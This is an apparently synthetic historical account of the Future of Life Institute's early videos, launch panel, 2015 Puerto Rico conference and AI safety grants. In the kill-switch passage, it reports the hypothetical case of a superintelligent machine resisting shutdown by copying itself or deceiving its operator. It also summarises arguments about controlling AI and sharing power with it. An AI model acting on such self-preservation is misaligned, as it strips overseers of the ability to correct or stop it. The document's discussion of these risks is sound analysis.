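# The Future of Life Institute's YouTube Channel and Early Videos, 2014 to 2016

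## The institute, its channel and the surviving record

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) is a non-profit organisation that works to reduce large-scale risks from powerful technologies, mainly artificial intelligence. Five people founded it in 2014: Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT and FLI's president; Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype; Anthony Aguirre, a physicist at the University of California, Santa Cruz; Viktoriya Krakovna, who joined Google DeepMind in 2016 to work on AI safety; and Meia Chita-Tegmark, a psychologist. They launched it at MIT on 24 May 2014 with a filmed panel discussion. By the end of 2016, FLI had published or promoted a small number of videos. Most were recorded talks and clips that other people had made, but one was a short explainer that reached a large audience. FLI apparently started its YouTube channel in the spring of 2016.

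A week after the launch, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), a Cambridge research centre that Tallinn had also helped to found, published FLI's mission statement in *A new existential risk reduction organisation has launched in Cambridge, Massachusetts* (2014). FLI's purpose was "to catalyze and support research and initiatives for safeguarding life" and to develop optimistic visions of the future. Tegmark explained in FLI's *2015 Making a Difference Annual Report* that people could learn from their mistakes with a weak technology such as fire, but he thought planning ahead was the better strategy for nuclear weapons, synthetic biology and future strong AI. This assumes that some mistakes are too large to allow a second try.

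### The ideas behind the videos

Much of what FLI's speakers said on camera depends on a few terms. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of permanent and drastic damage to humanity's future. Superintelligence is a machine intellect that far exceeds human ability in nearly every field. An intelligence explosion is one way it could arise. The mathematician I. J. Good described the idea in 1965. A machine smarter than people would also be better at designing machines, so it would design a smarter one, which would do the same again, leaving human intelligence far behind.

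Value alignment is the problem of making an AI system pursue what people actually want. Richard Mallah, FLI's director of AI projects, explained the problem in the podcast episode *FLI 2016* (2016). He said that advanced systems will not work from very explicit instructions but will have to make decisions based on what they think is right, and that even working out how to structure that question takes research. In the same episode, Krakovna described one technical approach, from Stuart Russell's group at Berkeley, as teaching an AI what humans want.

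Autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision, are a more immediate worry than superintelligence because they do not require it. In July 2015 FLI published an open letter calling for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons. FLI called its overall aim in these years "beneficial AI", meaning AI that is safe and good for society.

### Volunteers and a small outreach budget

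In the 2015 annual report, Tegmark described the team as almost all volunteers, and FLI said it paid only for jobs its unpaid board and volunteers could not do themselves, such as filing legal documents. Mallah, for example, had a full-time job at Cambridge Semantics in 2015. That year he also attended nearly a dozen AI conferences and workshops and wrote what was then FLI's most popular article.

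A year later, according to FLI's *2016 Making a Difference Annual Report*, the board was still unpaid and volunteers still did much of the work, but FLI now also had a very small group of full-time employees to oversee outreach and other projects. David Stanley, a neuroscience postdoc at Boston University, supervised volunteers who put in just over 300 hours during the year, equivalent to less than eight weeks of one full-time job.

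FLI spent $2.9 million in 2015, of which 3%, about $87,000, went to outreach. In 2016 it spent $2.6 million, and the outreach share rose to 7%, or about $180,000. Most of the rest went to research in both years, mainly as grants to the 37 teams FLI had chosen in 2015.

FLI did not publish a figure for video, but it wrote in both reports that its outreach money went mainly on its website, futureoflife.org. If "mainly" means more than half, all other outreach spending came to less than about $44,000 in 2015 and about $90,000 in 2016. FLI may also have charged some video costs to its nuclear or conference budgets, and the accounts do not include volunteer labour. Tegmark called the outreach efforts "fledgling" in his messages for both 2015 and 2016.

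FLI still drew wide press attention in 2015, the year of its Puerto Rico conference on AI and of Elon Musk's donation for research. By its own count, well over a thousand news articles and reports featured or mentioned its work that year. But that attention came through open letters, interviews and other people's outlets, and it cost FLI very little.

### A news site and a podcast

FLI's main outreach project was its website. Ariel Conn, who ran media and communications, described the site's relaunch in a year-end review, *2015* (2015). By October of that year, FLI wanted to draw public attention to more than AI, so it rebuilt the site around news and research on possible existential risks from AI, biotechnology, nuclear weapons and climate change. Conn wrote that the goal was to draw attention to the opportunities of technology as well as the risks.

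FLI dates the launch of its podcast to 2015 in *Our history*, a timeline on its website, but wrote in its 2016 annual report that it had launched a monthly podcast "in the fall" of that year. The Future of Life Institute episode list on the directory podm8 mostly resolves the conflict. An interview with Seth Baum about climate came out on 22 December 2015 and one with David Wright about nuclear weapons on 14 January 2016. After a six-month gap, episodes resumed on 25 July 2016 and came out at least once a month until the end of the year. So FLI made its first recordings in the winter of 2015–16, under the name "FLI Audio Files", and began the regular series in the second half of 2016.

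In March 2016, after reviewing this work closely, the grantmaker Open Philanthropy recommended $100,000 for FLI's general support. It had put $1,186,000 into FLI's AI research programme the year before. FLI had told it of four main plans for 2016, which did not list video separately: the news operation, a campaign for divestment from nuclear weapons makers, another AI safety conference, and travel to AI conferences. FLI needed about $150,000 to pay the news operation's two-person communications staff for a year.

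Open Philanthropy saw a case for FLI's news operation because its staff thought that media discussion of AI risk was often unclear and poorly informed, and that a dedicated outlet, with FLI's well-known advisers available for comment, might improve it. But they wrote that FLI's public content so far did not appear "highly likely to contribute to improved press coverage", though they added that the work was at an early stage and that their impression could be wrong. They were even less certain about the nuclear campaign, because they expected only a weak link between successful divestment and wider attitudes to nuclear policy.

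FLI staff reviewed that text before publication, and FLI does not seem to have published a separate reply. The closest thing to one is the outreach section of the 2016 annual report, where FLI wrote that its website and social media following had more than doubled in a year. That growth is evidence of reach, but it doesn't settle what Open Philanthropy had asked, which was whether the coverage was of high quality and whether FLI had become a recognised source on global catastrophic risks. The assessment also dates from just before FLI began to advertise its YouTube channel, so it is a judgement on articles far more than on videos.

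### When the channel opened

The earliest dated reference to the channel is in *FLI Spring Newsletter 2016* (2016), dated 31 May, which told readers that videos of all the speakers at a recent nuclear conference were on the conference page and on "our new YouTube channel". The previous newsletter on record, *FLI March, 2016 Newsletter* (2016), sent on 14 March, promoted two podcasts and reminded readers that they could watch the Go program AlphaGo play Lee Sedol live on YouTube. It did not mention an FLI channel, although that reminder would have been a natural place to do so.

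FLI probably opened the channel, or at least began to use it in earnest, between mid-March and the end of May 2016. A newsletter's failure to mention the channel is weak evidence, and an account can sit empty for years before anyone calls it new. But the conference at MIT on 2 April is a plausible reason for starting to use it then. The Belfer Center at Harvard listed the event as *Reducing the Dangers of Nuclear War*, and FLI counted 18 speakers and panelists. The channel's earliest known uploads are therefore talks about nuclear weapons, though FLI is better known for its work on AI.

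FLI's website also has a video section. The two oldest entries in its *Archives* of videos date from 8 and 29 March 2016, and the next is from June 2017. The section omits the launch panel and the talks from the nuclear conference, so it is not a complete list of what FLI uploaded.

The page dates also need care. One FLI page for *Why You Should Care About Nukes* (2016) is dated 29 March 2016, but Conn (2016) posted the same video under the same title with the date 30 October. FLI wrote in its annual report that it had "revealed" the video at the conference on 2 April. The March date is right, or very nearly, because the Lifeboat Foundation, a non-profit with a science blog, reposted the video with its description on 29 March, as its *Archive for the 'physics' category* (2016) shows.

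The table lists the videos from these years that have a title and at least an approximate date. When the upload date is unknown, the table gives the date of the event or of FLI's post.

| Kind | Date | Title or subject | Maker or host |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLI's own event | 24 May 2014 (event) | The Future of Technology: Benefits and Risks | On FLI's website; original uploader unclear |
| FLI's own uploads | 2 April 2016 (event); online by 31 May | Reducing the Dangers of Nuclear War, talks by all speakers | FLI's YouTube channel and conference page |
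| Recording by others | 30 June 2015 (event) | Are Superintelligent Computers Really A Threat to Humanity? | Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (event host) |
| Recording by others | Early 2016 | William Perry, My Journey at the Nuclear Brink | Talks at Google |
| Recording by others | 9 March 2016 (FLI's post) | John Oliver on nuclear weapons | Last Week Tonight |
| Joint production | 29 March 2016 | Why You Should Care About Nukes | MinutePhysics, with Tegmark and FLI |
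| Unclear | 8 March 2016 (FLI's page) | The Craziest Nuclear Weapons Policy That You've Never Heard Of | Not stated |

FLI's claim to two of these videos is fairly weak. FLI said that Henry Reich, who runs the YouTube channel MinutePhysics, and Tegmark "got together to produce" *Why You Should Care About Nukes*. The description that the Lifeboat Foundation copied includes thanks to FLI for helping to support the video, to Tegmark for guest narration and to Chita-Tegmark for her feedback, which suggests that FLI was a partner on someone else's channel. FLI later reported that the video had more than 1.3 million views. FLI's page for *The Craziest Nuclear Weapons Policy That You've Never Heard Of* (2016) has a title and a date but no description, so the video could be FLI's own work or a clip from elsewhere.

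FLI shared the recordings by others as recommendations. *ITIF panel on superintelligence with Russell and Soares* (Krakovna, 2015) pointed readers to a Washington think tank's debate two days after it took place. FLI did much the same with *Secretary William Perry Talks at Google*, an interview with the former US defence secretary, and with *John Oliver on Nuclear Weapons* (2016), an episode of a television comedy show. Recommending videos cost little, which suited FLI's budget, but a viewer in 2015 could follow FLI's video links without seeing anything FLI had made.

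No public record shows which videos FLI may have since deleted or made private, or how many views each video had at the time, apart from the few totals FLI printed. The list may well be missing several videos. The only two entries on AI, the launch panel and the think tank's debate, both predate the channel, and every 2016 entry is about nuclear weapons. Just after this period, Conn (2017) posted *BAI Videos*, a page of recorded AI talks from FLI's own Beneficial AI conference, held that January.

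The oldest entry is *FLI launch event @ MIT* (Tegmark, 2014), a page dated 24 May 2014 with the panel's video, transcript and photographs. The panel began at seven that evening, so Tegmark or a colleague must have added at least some of this material later. FLI called its YouTube channel new just over two years after the panel, so either the recording was first hosted elsewhere, or FLI already had an account and did little with it.

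## The launch panel at MIT, May 2014

FLI introduced itself to the public with a panel discussion called "The Future of Technology: Benefits and Risks". pgEd's *The Future of Technology* (2014), a listing from the Personal Genetics Education Project at Harvard, gives the time as seven to nine on a Saturday evening. The moderator was Alan Alda, who had acted in *M\*A\*S\*H* and worked on the television series *Scientific American Frontiers*. The panellists were the geneticists George Church and Ting Wu, the economics writer Andrew McAfee, the physicist Frank Wilczek and FLI's Jaan Tallinn.

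Most of these people already had ties to FLI. The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford named Tallinn, Church, Alda and Wilczek as FLI board members in an advance notice, though for everyone but Tallinn this probably meant the advisory board. Only McAfee and Wu were from outside FLI. Alda was therefore a friendly moderator doing his job when he pressed the panel with a sceptic's objection, and his question is weak evidence of what real sceptics thought in 2014.

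Three people spoke before the panel, including Susan Hockfield, a neuroscientist and former president of MIT, who talked about the upside of technology. Tegmark compared the pop singer Justin Bieber with Vasili Arkhipov, a Soviet naval officer who may have prevented a nuclear war but whose name hardly anyone knows. In October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, Arkhipov was aboard a submarine that American ships were trying to force to the surface, and he refused to agree to firing its nuclear torpedo. The comparison is about what people pay attention to, but Arkhipov's story also suggests that humanity got through 1962 partly by luck.

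Aguirre wanted positive visions of the future in place of Hollywood dystopia. This matched the mission statement that CSER printed a week later, which included "positive ways for humanity to steer its own course". But it was harder to plan an evening around such visions. FLI had given each panellist a topic in advance, and only McAfee's, "economic bounty and disparity", explicitly mentioned something good.

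### Biology, wages and drones

Church, who had started the Personal Genome Project, spoke about biology and intelligence together. He said that Watson, the IBM computer that beat two human champions at the quiz game *Jeopardy!* in 2011, used about 200,000 watts, while a human brain uses 20. If anything, this 10,000-fold difference understates the brain's advantage in efficiency, since Watson could do little besides answer questions and a brain also has a body to run. But the difference in power use doesn't limit what a machine can do, and an owner who can afford the electricity may not care that a brain uses less.

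Wu's subject was the public's understanding of genetics, which was also her work outside the panel, as director of the Personal Genetics Education Project.

McAfee had recently published *The Second Machine Age*, a bestseller about the economics of digital technology, and he spoke about jobs and wages. The "bounty" in his topic is the extra wealth that machines create, and the "disparity" is how unevenly it is divided. A country can get richer on average while many of its workers earn less, if machines do the work those workers were paid for. A machine can have this effect if it is cheaper than a person at a particular job, even if it isn't smarter than a person in general.

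Wilczek, who shared the 2004 Nobel Prize in Physics, discussed the military uses of AI, particularly cheap drone forces. Aircraft and trained crews are expensive, and a government that sends soldiers has to answer for those who die. Cheap drones weaken both restraints, and they are affordable for countries and groups that could never have paid for an air force.

### Tallinn's argument about superintelligence

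Tallinn had the most speculative topic, which FLI billed as "long-term AI and singularity scenarios". The singularity here is a point at which technological change becomes too fast for people to predict or follow. He began with Good's idea of an intelligence explosion.

He did not tie this to a date, and treated the timeline as uncertain. Uncertainty is sometimes taken as a reason to wait, but that only works if the necessary safety research is quick. If it might take decades, and the machine might also arrive within decades, then waiting for a clear warning could mean starting too late. (The opposite worry is that research done too early may be about the wrong kind of machine.)

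Tallinn next argued that nobody can simply program a machine to "be nice". A programmer has to turn an instruction into something a machine can carry out, but "nice" covers many judgements that people make without being able to write them down, and that they disagree about. A machine that follows a slightly wrong version of the instruction may behave well in ordinary cases but badly in ones its programmer never imagined.

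Tallinn argued that Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics fail to solve the problem. In Asimov's fiction, a robot may not injure a human being or, through inaction, allow one to come to harm. It must obey orders unless they conflict with this first law, and it must protect itself unless doing so conflicts with the first two. The word "harm" raises the same problem as "nice", since it's unclear whether surgery counts as harm, or letting someone smoke. A robot that took the clause about inaction seriously might have to stop people from doing most of the things they enjoy. Asimov himself based many of his plots on sensible-sounding laws that led robots to do something strange.

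Tallinn used the example of a thermostat to answer the common objection that worrying about machines' goals treats them like people, when machines have no goals and so cannot have bad ones. A thermostat measures the temperature of a room, compares it with a setting and turns the heating on or off to close the gap. It has no wants or feelings, but people can correctly predict what it will do by treating it as if it had a goal.

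This seems to be a good answer to the objection as stated, since it removes consciousness from the argument. But a thermostat has a narrow goal chosen by a person, and it cannot invent new ways to reach that goal. The case for a dangerous superintelligence also requires a machine that can plan and a goal that its makers got wrong, and the thermostat supports neither step. The second step rests on Tallinn's earlier point about "be nice". The argument depends more on that point than on Good's intelligence explosion, because a very fast rise in intelligence would be much less alarming if people knew how to tell the resulting machine what they wanted.

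### Kill switches and Chicken Little

The panel discussed whether a kill switch could work on a machine smarter than the people holding it. The difficulty arises when a system that pursues a goal, as a thermostat does, can also plan. A machine will do worse at almost any goal after someone switches it off, so one that understands its situation has a reason to keep the switch from being used, even if it has no fear of death. It might copy itself elsewhere or persuade the operator that everything is fine. A switch is still worth having for weaker systems and for machines that fail in obvious ways, but it is least dependable on a machine smarter than its operators, the case that worried Tallinn most.

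Church preferred altruism to a kill switch. A machine that cares about people would not need to be restrained from harming them, and its makers would not have to outwit it. The aim is hard to fault, but it faces Tallinn's problem, because "be altruistic" is no easier to program than "be nice". Altruism may also be harder to test than a switch. People can test a switch on a weak machine and repair the switch if it fails, but a machine that has only learned to act altruistically may look the same as one that is altruistic until the stakes are high.

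Alda raised the "Chicken Little" objection, that people who warn of catastrophe risk sounding like the folk-tale character who is hit by a falling acorn and tells everyone the sky is coming down. The objection has some force against FLI, since the largest risks it warns about have never happened, and a long run of quiet years will make the warnings look foolish whether or not they were sound. Tegmark's story about Arkhipov is probably the best evidence against the objection from that evening. In 1962 the danger was real, most people learned of the submarine incident only decades later, and the absence of a war proved very little about how safe they had been. The story helps less with superintelligence than with nuclear weapons, because there was no near miss to cite for superintelligence and the warning rested on argument alone.

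McAfee's disagreement was about who should decide. He objected to a "politburo" of experts, a reference to the committee that ran the Soviet Communist Party. Someone can accept that a technology is risky and still doubt that a small group of clever people should choose its course for everyone else, especially when the same group would be judging benefits that are hard to foresee, such as wealth and new kinds of work. FLI was not proposing to govern anything, and in CSER's summary the discussion was about how scientists can "advocate for safe technological progress", which leaves the decision with others. Still, FLI had a board of eminent scientists, so it had reason to take the complaint seriously. Notably, the complaint came from one of the two panellists outside FLI.

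The audience asked about human survival and about rights for AI. Tallinn had used the thermostat to set aside the question of whether a machine has an inner life, since the danger it poses depends on what it does. The question about rights makes this relevant again, because whether a machine deserves rights plausibly depends on whether it has an inner life.

### AI's share of the evening

Wilczek remarked that malignant AI was a main focus inside FLI, but the programme did not suggest this. Two of the five panellists were assigned AI. Wilczek was to cover near-term systems and weapons, and Tallinn was to cover long-term AI. Even CSER, which had good reason to notice the subject, listed AI after personal genetics in its account of the discussion.

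His remark fits FLI's plans. Its early projects included improving Wikipedia's articles on existential risk and bringing AI researchers together to develop safety guidelines. FLI intended to do less research and more outreach than FHI and CSER. A broad panel with a famous moderator suited outreach better than an evening on superintelligence would have.

FLI used the recording for outreach from the start, releasing the video and a transcript soon after the event. Tegmark's launch page introduces the video with nearly the same paragraph that had advertised the panel, changing "Welcome to a fascinating discussion" to an invitation to watch one. The warmest early notice came from CSER, which wrote that FLI "stands to become an important voice" on existential risk. CSER was a close ally, as Tallinn had helped to found both organisations, so its praise is little evidence of how people who were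 not already worried about such risks received the panel.

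## The Puerto Rico conference, January 2015

FLI held its first conference, "The Future of AI: Opportunities and Challenges", in San Juan, Puerto Rico, from 2 to 5 January 2015, seven months after the launch panel. The conference was private and entirely about AI. About 80 people attended. FLI's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015) gives the full programme and names 79 of them in the caption to the group photograph.

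Many attendees built AI. The organising committee of 11 included all three founders of DeepMind, which Google had bought a year earlier, as well as Peter Norvig of Google and Eric Horvitz of Microsoft. Other attendees came from economics, law and the small field of AI safety. Tallinn, FLI and CSER provided funding and organisational support. The goal was to find research that would increase the benefits of AI and avoid its pitfalls.

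FLI did not admit journalists, and nobody could share a participant's talk or statements without that person's permission. FLI called this "Chatham House Rules", but it was stricter than the usual rule, which lets people repeat what they heard as long as they don't reveal who said it. FLI said it did this to make the discussions candid and constructive. FLI did not announce the conference until 11 January, six days after it ended.

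### The programme

Four speakers gave overview talks on Saturday morning, each on a different theme. Ryan Calo of the University of Washington spoke on law and Erik Brynjolfsson of MIT on economics. Richard Sutton of the University of Alberta, a leading researcher on reinforcement learning (in which a machine learns from rewards), asked how and when people would create human-level AI. Stuart Russell of Berkeley, co-author of the standard AI textbook, spoke on the long-term future.

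The other four sessions lasted three hours each. Andrew McAfee, who had been on the MIT panel, spoke in the economics session alongside James Manyika of the consultancy McKinsey and Michael Osborne of Oxford. They discussed how to gain the wealth that AI could create without doing too much damage to the labour market.

On Sunday morning Demis Hassabis of DeepMind, Dileep George of the start-up Vicarious and Tom Mitchell of Carnegie Mellon discussed whether and when human-level AI would arrive, and by what route. Engineers might design it or copy the workings of a human brain in software. The organisers asked everyone to save questions about machines' goals and ethics for the afternoon.

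The afternoon session was called "Intelligence explosion: science or fiction?" The speakers were Tallinn, Elon Musk, Bart Selman of Cornell, and Nick Bostrom, the Oxford philosopher who had published *Superintelligence* in 2014. The panel that followed included Shane Legg of DeepMind and Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on AI safety. They were to consider whether people could contain a superintelligent machine or make it friendly, and what anyone could do in 2015 to improve the odds.

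Law and ethics came last, on Monday morning, with Joshua Greene of Harvard, Heather Roff Perkins of the University of Denver and David Vladeck of Georgetown. The organisers used self-driving cars to illustrate the legal problem. If the cars halved the 32,000 annual deaths on American roads, manufacturers would face 16,000 lawsuits from the families of those killed and get no thanks from the people saved, who wouldn't know that a safer car had saved them.

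### Slides and no recordings

In *AI Conference*, FLI's announcement of 11 January, Galef (2015) wrote, "Most of the speakers have posted their talks." FLI almost certainly meant PDF files, not videos, because its programme lists 17 speakers, with links to PDFs for 13 of them and to recordings for none. The four speakers without a PDF are Calo, Hassabis, Musk and Vladeck.

The only sign of a recording from that month concerns Musk's donation to FLI, which he announced on 15 January. Business Insider (2015) quoted him from "a YouTube video announcing his decision", saying that AI safety should probably get much more money. Business Insider did not identify who uploaded the video or where it was filmed, and FLI did not mention it in its *January 2015 Newsletter* (Galef, 2015) or on its conference pages. If FLI uploaded it, FLI was using YouTube more than a year before it called its channel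 new, but Musk or a news outlet could equally have uploaded it. The quotation is about the donation and is not evidence that anyone filmed the conference.

FLI handled video very differently at its next AI conference, held at Asilomar in California in January 2017. *Beneficial AI 2017* (Conn, 2017) marks 12 of the 14 talks with named speakers, and all eight panels, as having a video. The 12 include talks by Calo and Hassabis, who have neither video nor slides online from 2015. Musk joined a panel on superintelligence with the writer Sam Harris, who listed the panel on his website as *Superintelligence* (2017) within the month.

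FLI still needed each speaker's approval in 2017, so the permission rule alone doesn't explain why there are no videos of the 2015 conference. Perhaps nobody brought a camera to Puerto Rico, or perhaps speakers were less willing to be filmed. FLI also had paid staff and a YouTube channel by 2017. Even then it did not post everything, and its page for the grantees' workshop just before the 2017 conference links to slides but no videos.

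### What the speakers' files contain

Tallinn's file is a full script, which makes it the closest thing to a recording. He apparently wrote it before the new year, since he dated a 2014 essay to "earlier this year", and his talk may have differed slightly. His main claim was that people must increase the capabilities of intelligent systems and constrain their behaviour at the same time.

He borrowed an example from Russell. Suppose a programmer tells a self-driving car to reach its destination as quickly as possible. The passengers will arrive covered in vomit, with police helicopters behind them. A speed limit won't help much, because the car will still accelerate and brake as hard as it can. The programmer left acceleration out of the goal, so the car may push it to an extreme. The example is a more concrete case of the problem Tallinn had raised at MIT with "be nice".

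Tallinn asked his audience of AI builders to promote a culture of care in their organisations and to stop using what he called the doomsayers argument, a version of Alda's Chicken Little objection based on history's many false prophets of doom. His counterexample was a report by Manhattan Project physicists on whether a nuclear explosion could ignite the atmosphere. The report is a good answer to anyone who thinks only cranks study such questions. But the physicists concluded that the atmosphere was safe, so their report supports checking a warning rather than believing it.

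Nobody had a comparable calculation for superintelligence. Tallinn seems to have seen this weakness, because he told safety researchers to write code and build formal models so that others would stop mistaking their work for "post-modernist babbling". He compared AI to a rocket, which needs acceleration first, with steering gradually becoming the main concern, and he did not ask developers to slow down.

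Sutton used his slides to attack the idea of control. In *Creating Human-level AI*, he gave a 25% chance of human-level AI by 2030, a 50% chance by 2040 and a 10% chance that it would never come. He based his view of how it would come on the history of work on chess, Go, language and vision, where researchers had expected human ideas about the problem to matter most, but large amounts of computation or data had mattered more. He projected that a computer would be world champion at Go in 2025. AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world, in March 2016.

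Sutton's last slides were on what he called the "enslavement problem". He defined a slave as one who works for another against their will and would stop if nobody forced them. He thought slavery was wrong and unstable, so people who made superintelligent slaves would be making superintelligent adversaries. "Many here are trying to make slavery work", he told the room. He wanted people to accept that they would not control every AI, and to develop laws and customs for sharing power with AIs.

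This argument seems fair against plans to lock up a machine that wants to get out, but it is less convincing against value alignment. A machine that already wants what people want isn't working against its will, so by Sutton's definition it isn't a slave. His proposal also depends on the machines having a reason to keep to a shared arrangement once they are much more powerful than people, and the slides don't give one.

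In *The Road Ahead*, Bostrom was more concerned with what the people in the room should do next. He began with four surveys of when human-level machine intelligence would arrive. The combined answers gave a 10% chance by 2022, 50% by 2040 and 90% by 2075, so Sutton's even odds matched the survey figure. Most AI researchers at the conference guessed a date before 2060, according to Futurism's *What is AI?*. Bostrom then distinguished a fast takeoff, in which AI goes from human level to superintelligence in minutes to days, from one lasting months or years and one lasting decades or centuries. The speed matters because a fast takeoff would leave people little time to correct problems.

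His list of needs included theoretical progress on controlling such a system, trust between AI developers and safety researchers, and safety experts whom companies would be able and willing to hire. He also proposed a "Common Good Principle", under which people would develop superintelligence only for the benefit of all humanity and in the service of widely shared ethical ideals. He added, presumably for the companies present, that they could still earn commercial rewards.

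### The case for privacy and its cost

FLI had a reasonable case for holding the conference behind closed doors. DeepMind and Vicarious were competitors, and an AI researcher who admits to worries about AI in front of a journalist may see those worries in a headline the next day. Tallinn said in his talk that reporters had "a lot of appetite for these topics". He wanted to use that interest to spread good arguments without fuelling public hysteria or damaging trust between safety researchers and the rest of the field.

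Judging by the files, the prepared talks needed little privacy. Sutton's remark about slavery was blunt, and Tallinn described moments of "internal turmoil" on DeepMind's board, when he was fascinated as a technologist and concerned as a safety activist. Both men let FLI publish these remarks. Privacy probably mattered most for the panels, since people there had to answer each other without a script.

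The panels also took up most of the event. A typical session had a few 20-minute talks, so one with three speakers would leave about two hours for discussion, none of which became public. Outsiders can read Sutton's accusation but can't find out whether anyone in the room answered it. They know that Legg and Yudkowsky sat on the same panel about the intelligence explosion, but not whether they agreed. They have nothing from Musk or Hassabis, whom the public would probably have been most interested to hear.

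The conference only recommended research, and nobody was required to follow its recommendations. As a private meeting of experts on a Caribbean island, it is still an obvious target for McAfee's complaint about a "politburo".

### A letter, a research agenda and $10 million

The main public release was an open letter, which FLI published as the conference became public. In his talk, Tallinn thanked participants for signing it, so it was already circulating among them. CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015) reported over 70 signatories on 11 January. The total had reached nearly 7,000 when *AI Magazine* printed the letter in its winter issue as *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015). FLI's page for the letter, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence: An Open Letter* (2015), dated 28 October, lists over 8,000.

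Most of these people may not have been AI experts. The magazine's editor noted that signatories included artists, filmmakers and health-care professionals. The early signatories are better evidence of support within the field than the total. Yann LeCun, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, three of the best-known researchers in deep learning, all signed, and none is in the conference photograph.

The signatories agreed to something fairly modest, and a person could sign without believing in an intelligence explosion. The letter describes a "broad consensus" that AI research is progressing steadily and that its effect on society will probably grow. The signatories recommended research to make AI "robust and beneficial", which they summed up as "our AI systems must do what we want them to do".

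The letter came with a longer document on research priorities. *The future of artificial intelligence*, a post from CRASSH, a research centre at Cambridge, described the document as a result of the conference. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2015) published it as an article, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, and presented its contents as examples, not a complete list. The subjects ranged from economics and law to computer security and formal methods, which are mathematical ways of checking that a system does what its designers specified. The signatories called this a significant expansion of a field that had mostly worked on techniques "neutral with respect to purpose". A search algorithm, for instance, works equally well for helpful and harmful goals.

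Musk's $10 million followed on 15 January. In FLI's press release, *Elon Musk donates $10M to keep AI beneficial*, which Siegel (2015) posted the same day, Musk credited the letter, saying that leading AI researchers were calling AI safety important and that he agreed with them. CSER (2015) noted that he had just taken part in the conference, and reported that most of the money would go to technical research, with the rest for fields such as economics, law and ethics. Open Philanthropy Project staff, in *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015), praised FLI for organising the conference quickly and getting "a decisive result" from it. They had by then added their own money to the research programme, so they weren't neutral, but a large donation within two weeks of the conference does support their judgment.

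### How the news travelled

The text of the letter does not contain the words "risk", "danger" or "safety". It mentions "potential pitfalls" once, in summarizing the case for research, and its most dramatic sentence is the hopeful claim that ending disease and poverty is "not unfathomable". CIO's headline, *Tech industry wants to develop AI, smart machines sensibly*, had a similar tone, but the line beneath it was about AI "developing beyond human control".

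The headlines got wilder after Musk's donation. They included Engadget's *Elon Musk donates $10M to keep AI from going full Skynet* (2015), a reference to the murderous computer network in the *Terminator* films, and The Christian Science Monitor's *Elon Musk spends $10 million to stop robot uprising* (2015). The car website Jalopnik went furthest with *Elon Musk Just Donated $10 Million To Keep Robots From Murdering You* (2015), though the article quoted FLI's sober press release at length.

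Reporters were not solely to blame for these headlines. Musk had already called AI "potentially more dangerous than nukes", and when he announced the donation he joked, "It's all fun & games until someone loses an I". The subject of the headlines had also come up at the conference, where Tallinn ended his talk with a picture of a dead universe. The letter left that subject out. This probably helped it attract signatures from researchers who would not have endorsed Tallinn's closing lines, but it also left newspapers to describe the danger in their own way. These few headlines are a small sample of the coverage, as FLI's newsletter listed 15 outlets that had covered the letter, including the BBC and the *Financial Times*.

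The slides got a warmer but much smaller reception. On an online forum whose members had discussed AI risk for years, one member announced that the files were available, called the conference a landmark and was delighted that the subject was going mainstream. A reader was puzzled that the post named Sam Harris as a participant when the linked list did not. The biographies in FLI's *The Future of AI* (2015) omit Harris, although he is sitting in the front of the group photograph. Another reader was impressed by the turnout and asked for highlights or conclusions.

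## Grantees, borrowed lectures and explainers, 2015 to 2016

At the start of July 2015, FLI announced the first grants from Musk's donation. It had chosen 37 research teams from nearly 300 applicants and planned to give them about $7 million from Musk and Open Philanthropy, according to FLI's *$11M AI safety research program launched*. A later FLI page, *2015 AI Safety Grant Program*, lists the first round as $6.5 million. One grant of $1.5 million went to Bostrom for a centre on AI policy at Oxford and Cambridge.

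Several teams took up the problem Tallinn had raised at MIT, that nobody can simply tell a machine to "be nice". Owain Evans wanted to write programs that infer what people want from their choices. Existing methods assumed that people always choose as well as they can, so if a student put off an essay, a program might infer that the student didn't want to write it. Evans planned to allow for procrastination, impulse and bad planning. Tom Dietterich, president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), proposed systems that detect situations their designers didn't anticipate, avoid unsafe actions and ask a person for help. FLI also recommended four grants for conferences and education, together worth about $449,000. Judging by their titles, none was for making videos.

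The announcement came out in the same week as the film *Terminator Genisys*. Tegmark objected to the film's scenario because "it distracts from the real issues" that future AI would raise, not because he worried it would come true. The headlines that January gave him good reason to complain, although he was also giving reporters a link to a new film. His objection didn't help much, and Vice ran its interview with Ben Rubinstein, who had a $100,000 grant to study how machine learning can go wrong, under the headline "We Spoke to a Researcher Working to Stop AI from Killing Us All".

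### The grantees' workshop in Phoenix

On 13 February 2016, eleven grantees presented their research at a workshop on AI, ethics and safety at AAAI's annual conference in Phoenix, Arizona. Conn (2016), in *X-risk News of the Week*, described an afternoon of talks on building ethics into AI systems, keeping them within safety constraints and aligning their values with people's. FLI's programme (2016) ends with a panel on the most promising ways to keep AI beneficial, and lists Russell as one of the six speakers.

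Paul Christiano's talk was called "Counterfactual Human Oversight". His grant proposal explains the idea. A person could approve every decision an AI system makes, which is safe but becomes slow and expensive as the system gets more capable. Or the system could pursue a goal with no oversight, which avoids that expense but is dangerous if the goal is wrong. Christiano wanted to study a middle course, in which the system does what a human operator would have done if asked. The main difficulty, he noted, is that the system might predict the operator wrongly and do harm.

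Conn (2016), in *AAAI Safety Workshop Highlights*, describes Toby Walsh's "Why the Technological Singularity May Never Happen" as perhaps the most contested talk. Walsh said that people's general knowledge had grown over time while their capacity to learn had stayed about the same. He seems to have meant that a machine could likewise keep gaining knowledge without getting better at becoming smarter. An obvious reply is that people can't redesign their own brains, whereas Good's argument is about a machine that can design a better machine. Someone in the room may well have said so, but there is no known recording of the workshop. FLI published a programme, a written account and some photographs.

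The following day Dietterich gave his presidential address, in which he opposed offensive autonomous weapons "without a human in the loop". FLI's open letter of July 2015 had called for a ban on them. In its 2016 annual report, FLI said the letter had contributed to a United Nations decision to set up a group of governmental experts on the subject. Two grantees, Heather Roff and Peter Asaro, discussed these weapons on FLI's audio podcast in November 2016. FLI's short film about the weapons, *Slaughterbots*, came out in 2017.

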